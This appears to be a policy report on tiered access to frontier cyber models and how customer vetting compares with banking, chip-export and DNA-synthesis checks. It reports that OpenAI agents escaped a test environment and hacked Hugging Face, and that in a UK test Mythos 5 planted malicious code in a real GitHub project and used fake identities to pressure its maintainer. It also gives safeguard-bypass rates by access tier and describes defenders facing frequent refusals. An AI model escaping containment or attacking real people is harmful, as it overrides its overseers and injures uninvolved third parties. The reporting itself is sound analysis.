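Large companies got a six-month head start on Mythos, from its April launch until Anthropic opened applications in October. OpenAI accepted applications earlier, but it too favoured established vendors as distributors. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major cybersecurity vendors in August. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the model's early users.

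Booz Allen, a large American government contractor with early access to Mythos Preview, says one of its analysts used the model to review eight working systems, made up of 138 code repositories, in 12 days. A review of that size used to take a larger team several months. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't cover what the analyst missed. If it is roughly right, a small consultancy without the model would have struggled to match Booz Allen's price for the same work.

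Anthropic chose its first partners because their software is important. That reason applies less to partners that mainly sell security services, whose competitors may be just as able to use the model well. Amazon and Google, two of the rivals among the first partners, are also investors in Anthropic.

Anthropic competes with security start-ups through Claude Security. A start-up that wants to sell a similar scanning tool based on Mythos 5 needs Anthropic to approve its product, and until then it has to compete using a weaker model. Anthropic argues that the fastest way to help hospitals and utilities is to put Mythos into the security products they already use. This is reasonable for hospitals, which mainly want their security flaws fixed, but it favours the companies they already buy from.

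Access tier also matters a great deal to small firms that sell penetration tests. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for different access tiers.

| Access | Attempts the safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The test Help Net Security describes consisted of multistage attacks, so Defense Access may still work well for analysing malware or checking a reported flaw. But a testing firm that can't get the higher tier can hardly use Claude for the work it sells. A young firm with no accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw has to wait until its business registration is a year old.

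Companies outside the programmes can also run into refusals during an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed this problem, but it does so only for companies that apply in advance, because a two-day review is too slow for an attack already under way.

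Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, but did not say how many. Figures on the competitive effect would be even more useful, since Booz Allen's account is only an anecdote about speed. If approved security firms have taken more contracts from unapproved competitors since April than before, early access may have distorted the market.

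### Independent researchers and maintainers

Max Justicz, a co-founder of the start-up Charge Robotics, looks for security flaws as a hobby. He joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look through some code in which he had found a flaw years earlier and find others at least as bad. Two hours later it had found one that could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw to the Debian Project, which maintains the code, and Debian issued a patch.

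Justicz nevertheless complained that OpenAI appeared to have recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding flaws. Fernholz reports this as Justicz's impression and gives no before-and-after test. The complaint is plausible because, by the end of November, Blue users were getting the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general model. It also fits OpenAI's August test, in which Blue barely increased the number of advanced attack requests that the model completed. But Justicz found a severe flaw while using Blue, so his case also shows that the tier can help find serious flaws.

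Individuals can't move up to Daybreak Red or to Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI told them in October that they would lose Daybreak Blue through the API on 20 November. Their API keys would keep working, but the usual refusals would return, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). They could still use Blue in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or switch to a business account. Losing Blue in the API matters most to researchers who have written their own software to scan many projects automatically.

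OpenAI says it wants to extend Daybreak to organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. It has some reason to keep individuals out of the higher tier, because a photo of a driver's licence is very little evidence of what its owner will do with a working exploit. The security professionals in Fernholz's article counter that attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That is true of attackers who find such a model good enough, but others might still prefer GPT-6 Cyber.

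Maintainers of open-source software also have to repair the flaws that other people's models keep finding. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access gives large companies a head start, while the open-source projects they depend on lack comparable security budgets. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 previously unknown flaws. It sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which help, but someone who knows the code still has to check them.

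Anthropic's figures suggest that the partners' own systems got most of the attention at first. Some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, though unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published what share of these the partners have repaired. Anthropic found another 5,500 flaws by scanning open-source software between April and October. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since the partners were many organisations with a lot of private code, but a difference of more than twenty to one gives some support to O'Shei's concern.

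In August, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers find and repair flaws. It had already donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, so the fund could pay for roughly 29 searches of that size if the two companies' costs were similar. The fund is about a third of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered during the Mythos Preview launch, mostly to much richer organisations.

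The fund doesn't do much directly for a lone volunteer. Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants to organisations, and credits cover use of the model but not the hours a maintainer spends checking its reports. OpenAI's much larger $1 billion programme subsidises access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. A small water company may qualify, but the maintainer of the software it uses probably won't.

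### Universities and safety researchers

A university can get Defense Access for the team that protects its network, but that doesn't necessarily help its researchers. A doctoral student who wants to find out whether Mythos deceives its users isn't defending a system and may have no record of reporting software flaws. The student can study the public model, Fable, but its safeguards block or redirect many of the requests a researcher would want to test on Mythos.

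The UK institute's work on Mythos 5 shows what can be learned with fuller access. In a test in July, the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the institute found the model would carry on even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

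Anthropic had switched off its usual public safeguards for that test, so a university laboratory with an ordinary account couldn't have repeated it properly. Other researchers have to rely on what Anthropic and the British government publish. The institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1, reported by a single source, would be a loss for the same reason if true.

Hurel points out in an article for RUSI that nobody has settled how much access an outside tester needs. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU asks developers to provide "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Some security researchers who got access said they didn't understand what kind they had been given. Hurel also writes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it regulates them, which may help explain why the EU sent its cybersecurity agency to the talks with Anthropic.

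There is less evidence about universities than about governments. The companies don't publish refusals, and academics who are unsure whether they qualify may choose another model to study. Safety research would then concentrate on weaker models, and the published papers wouldn't show why.

### Identity documents and personal data

Anthropic also asks some ordinary Claude users for a physical, government-issued identity document. Persona runs these checks, as it does for OpenAI. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, users get more attempts if a photo is blurred or a document has expired, and can then contact Anthropic through a form. Extra attempts don't help someone who has no accepted document. Forum complaints about OpenAI's new check suggest that having a document may not be enough either.

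Some people could pass the vetting but don't want to go through it. Security researchers often publish under pseudonyms because the companies whose flaws they expose sometimes threaten to sue them. A pseudonymous researcher with years of credited discoveries, the record Anthropic wants to see, would still have to give Persona a legal name. Forrester, a market research company, expects privacy to be a challenge for Anthropic and thinks some users may leave.

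The sharpest privacy dispute concerned people who had already given OpenAI their documents. On 30 October, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that from 29 November it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. According to the e-mail quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026), this would apply "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off". Individual members had to use a security mode that switched that setting off automatically, so OpenAI had previously kept their sessions out of training.

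Those sessions can contain unfixed flaws, clients' code and a researcher's methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that users told OpenAI it would be training models to compete with their businesses. Their complaint closely resembles OpenAI's complaint about distillation, in which a company uses the results of someone else's work to train a competing product.

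OpenAI promised a separate opt-out within hours. Its safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told Johnson that members could continue to opt out of training, and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. In the e-mail, however, OpenAI had said it would use the sessions "to improve our models", and had listed safeguards as one of the purposes. OpenAI may always have intended what Matin described, but members couldn't have known that from the e-mail.

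Business customers were exempt from the start. AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026) concludes that a contract protects a company's data, while an individual depends on terms that OpenAI can change by e-mail. An independent researcher can therefore face a closer identity check than an employee of a large firm and still get weaker protection for their work.

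### Whether customers have gone elsewhere

In her RUSI article, Hurel warns that countries will look elsewhere if the United States keeps restricting access. As context, she cites several signs of interest in alternatives to American models. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a domestic frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed more support for European AI.

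Qwen's downloads and the national AI projects don't show that restricted access caused anyone to switch. Qwen is free to download and easy to adapt, which would make it popular even if Anthropic sold Mythos to everyone. A company that downloads it may also still be a customer of an American lab, using Qwen for routine work and Claude for harder problems. Some of the national projects are older than the restrictions. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, two months before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

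The direct evidence that users leave is weaker. After OpenAI's e-mail about training data, some security specialists said online that they would leave Daybreak, according to Infobae. People often say this in the first hours of a dispute, before the company has backed down. Forrester's remark that users may move to other developers or run models on their own computers is a forecast.

An aggregator that sells many developers' models probably has better data. It could compare what its European customers bought before and after 12 June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would have to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of Kimi K3, which came out a month later and was attractive in its own right. A lasting shift that began in June and was larger in Europe than in the United States would be fairly good evidence that the ban drove customers away, because Americans lost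 the models at the same time but had less reason to fear losing them again.

### How far the excluded overlap with the copiers

Excluding companies in China or under majority Chinese ownership has the clearest connection to copying, because the large campaigns that Anthropic and the American agencies describe came from Chinese companies. But it also shuts out many Chinese businesses that have never trained a model. The other exclusions have much less connection to copying. No public evidence suggests that ENISA, the British institute or Anthropic's foreign staff were copying anything, and the delays in Europe did not visibly hinder the companies that were.

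A customer's size is a poor guide to the risk that it will train its own model on another model's output. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview on the first day, have the computing power and money to train a frontier model on 6.4 billion tokens of output, and a volunteer maintainer usually has neither.

Identity checks are better suited to preventing copying, since Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the copying campaigns it described in February. Even so, most of the people they keep out could be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with 10 million honest users asks everyone for an identity document, and 1% of those users can't or won't provide one. The developer loses 100,000 honest users. If the check also stops all 24,000 fraudulent accounts, about four-fifths of the blocked accounts belong to honest people. That share would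 be higher if some copiers got through with borrowed documents.

People who copy models also choose which kinds of users to pose as. The routes that fraudulent accounts exploited most at Anthropic were those for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, where a new account with little history looks normal. These are three of the groups that already have the most trouble getting the strongest models. If Anthropic responds by asking such applicants for a longer record, a well-funded copier can look for someone who has one and pay to use their account, but a student who has just found a first security flaw cannot.

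## How well customer checks work in other industries

Banks, chip exporters and makers of synthetic DNA have spent years trying to screen out a few unwanted buyers from among mostly honest customers. Outsiders have tried to measure how often those buyers get through, but nobody has yet done this for the vetting of AI customers.

### Banks

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require a bank to find out who a customer is before opening an account, and to monitor the account afterwards. Egan and Heim summarise the American rules in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A bank must verify each customer's identity, find out who owns or controls a corporate customer, look harder at riskier customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. Owners generally include anyone with a stake of at least 25% or substantial control.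 By contrast, Anthropic's ownership rule covers only majority stakes.

American bank reporting rules did little until regulators enforced them. From 1972 to 1985 regulators let banks ignore the rules, and most did. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers split larger sums across days and accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

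Authorities recover very little criminal money. UN News (2011) reported a UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimate that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities were seizing "much less than one per cent" of illicit flows. interest.co.nz gives the UN's worldwide figure as 0.2% and cites a 2016 estimate of 1.1% for Europe from Europol, the EU's police agency. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol comparing about $3 billion recovered each year with $3 trillion in criminal income and more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

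All these percentages depend on a guess at how much criminal money there is. Even the seizures are poorly counted. At a UN meeting described by CND Blog (2023), one speaker said countries froze or confiscated an average of $12.8 million each per year. That average covered only the countries that had reported, and the speaker asked for better data.

Customer checks may also have benefits besides recovered money. The seizure rate doesn't count the loss to a drug dealer who keeps cash at home because a bank would report it, or a bank record that helps to convict someone years later. Pol's earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the seizure rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Although the rate is decent evidence that most criminal money gets through, it is poor evidence of how much crime the rules deter.

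Honest customers pay for the checks in fees and sometimes lose their accounts. Pol concludes that the rules penalise banks, taxpayers and ordinary citizens more than criminals. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a charity that works in Syria, and checking the charity's payments costs $2,000. The bank saves money by closing the account, even if it has no doubts about the charity. Bankers call this de-risking. An AI developer has a similar incentive to reject a two-person security firm in an unfamiliar country, since a careful review could easily cost more than the firm will spend.

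### Advanced chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers have to consider who will really use the chips, because selling to an innocent-looking buyer is illegal if the seller knows the chips will go on to a prohibited one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. Sellers therefore can't ignore obvious warning signs. Commerce Department officers can also visit buyers after delivery to check whether the chips are still there.

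Many AI chips have reached China anyway. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips diverted to China through the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch combined two estimates to reach it. For the first, 530,000, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. For the second, 700,000, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market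 by the amounts they were thought to sell. The closeness of the two estimates is reassuring, though both draw on some of the same press reports.

The share of chip smuggling that becomes public is mostly guesswork, and Epoch used a range of 10% to 80%. If the 300,000 publicly alleged chips all reached China, the total number smuggled would be 375,000 at 80% and 3 million at 10%. Epoch's central guess of 25% is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

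A recent prosecution shows how even an in-person inspection can fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment says he helped set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China.

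EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes that used seemingly legitimate intermediaries, relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia. A CBS News investigation, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, so sellers could infer little from a buyer's American address about where those chips would end up.

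The checks do make smuggled chips more expensive. The chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch, though scarcity probably accounts for some of that. Paying double to fill a data centre with chips is a serious expense even for a large company, but it would add only $256,000 to the price of the 6.4 billion output tokens in the earlier example, at Fable 5.2's rate.

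Export controls can burden honest buyers because of where they are. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. A Brazilian university can therefore get these chips only if its supplier has a licence, but an American company's office in the same city is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the same rule will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that don't already have approval.

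### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and many also check whether the customer is suited to handle the material. These checks have largely been voluntary in the United States. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, account for an estimated 80% of world production.

In October 2023, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested customer checks, with the FBI's approval, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that 36 of them shipped the fragments, even though the buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and gave a false affiliation.

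Membership of the consortium made almost no difference to whether a supplier shipped the order. Twelve of the 13 members did, according to an opinion piece in DC Journal, which means that 24 of the 25 other suppliers did too. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. According to UNMC, the team concluded that nearly all the screening practices then in use had failed.

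The test measured how well the checks stopped someone who was trying to get past them. They may work much better against a student who orders something dangerous out of ignorance, but a company that copies AI models behaves far more like Esvelt's team than the student.

The US government had already called for ways to stress-test DNA screening in its October 2023 executive order on AI. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the research consortium EBRC, then announced further tests for 2024 and 2025, using customers with different backgrounds and orders with different levels of risk. EBRC wanted to learn how suppliers check the customer and the sequence, and how they follow up a warning. AI developers could test their own programmes this way, by paying people to apply under false pretences and publishing how many got in.

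Honest buyers of DNA seem to face little inconvenience, which is partly why the checks are weak. Having a person review an order costs money, and a supplier that asks for paperwork risks losing the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

### What carries over to AI models

The DNA test has the clearest lesson for AI developers, because a supplier that refused the order couldn't stop 36 others from filling it. A copier turned away by Anthropic can likewise go to another developer that sells a similar model to the public. Governments tackled this problem in banking by agreeing on common standards. An international body, the Financial Action Task Force, names countries that fall short, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information, while AI developers have no system as extensive.

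In every industry, a check can correctly identify the direct customer and still miss the real user, who may be acting through an intermediary. Money launderers use shell companies, chip smugglers use resellers, and people who copy AI models use proxy services that resell access.

Records are most useful after someone is caught. Epoch points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments, so authorities eventually detect more smuggling than they intercept. An AI developer gets the same benefit only if it has kept its logs, which it won't have for customers with zero data retention.

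The goods differ in ways that matter for how well checks can work.

| What the buyer gets | What the seller sees afterwards | What the seller can take back | How far one leak goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank account | Every transaction | Money still in the account | The sum that was moved |
| An AI chip | Nothing, unless it inspects | Nothing | One chip, in one place |
| Synthetic DNA | Nothing | Nothing | A small amount may be enough |
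| Model outputs | Every request, though it may not store them | Future access, but not saved replies | As many copies as anyone wants |

Stopping half of all chip smuggling would halve the number of smuggled chips Chinese developers get, but blocking the same share of leaks from AI customers might achieve almost nothing, because every rival can train on the same leaked file. A useful file can be small enough to fit on any memory stick, since a thousand replies were enough for the *s1* experiment.

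A developer has one big advantage over a chip exporter. Like the cloud providers Egan and Heim describe, it can see how much each customer uses and shut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip. Nobody could fool Anthropic with dummy servers either, because Claude runs on computers that belong to the company or its cloud partners. But recognising a bad customer is still difficult. Banks also see every transaction, and by most estimates authorities recover only about 1% or less of criminal money.

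Model outputs also go out of date quickly. A chip smuggled in 2024 still works in 2026, but few people trying to copy a model would now want outputs from a 2024 one. A four-month delay would therefore be a disappointing result for a check on chip buyers, but it might satisfy a developer protecting its newest model.

### Know-your-customer rules for AI

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to extend the banks' rules to companies that rent out computing power. Cloud providers would check only customers who rented enough to train a frontier model. The threshold would start at around the amount used for GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of models in 2023. The provider would identify the customer's directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, watch for unexpected changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers would also share information, so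 that a customer couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting a project among them. They could measure use without reading anyone's data, because they already bill by the hour for each chip.

The scheme would miss most distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so one pass through 6.4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

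Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 10,000 times as many. A cloud provider would notice a laboratory training a base model from scratch, but not one training an existing model on copied answers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. Blank Rome explains that it would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the digital rights group CDT objected that providers could tell who was foreign only by demanding proof from Americans as well, and argued that part of the reporting duty would conflict with a federal privacy law. AGORA's database of AI rules lists the proposal as not enacted in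 its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, Baker McKenzie reported. It would let the Commerce Department control the remote use of American technology as well as physical exports. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also wants KYC checks to be mandatory for cloud providers. The bill still hadn't become law when the department issued its rule on remote computing in November. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the department clearly has the authority for every part of that rule.

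The November rule is the nearest thing to Egan and Heim's scheme now in force, though it works through chip suppliers, which have to ask foreign data centres whether their customers include Chinese companies. If a data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement starts at computing power equal to roughly 750 H100s. It also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so the supplier has to consider whom the data centre's customers are working for. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published programme rules contain no such requirement.

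In a separate rule from January 2026, the department made Chinese buyers of licensed chips responsible for some checks. They must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. American officials will have trouble checking how rigorous those procedures are.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) mandates for AI. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that regulators couldn't reliably separate dangerous cyber work from routine work, and that some companies would give up security work to avoid the scrutiny. It says the government should try heavier penalties, better enforcement and better security practices before imposing such checks. But it accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas,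 which fits Project Glasswing.
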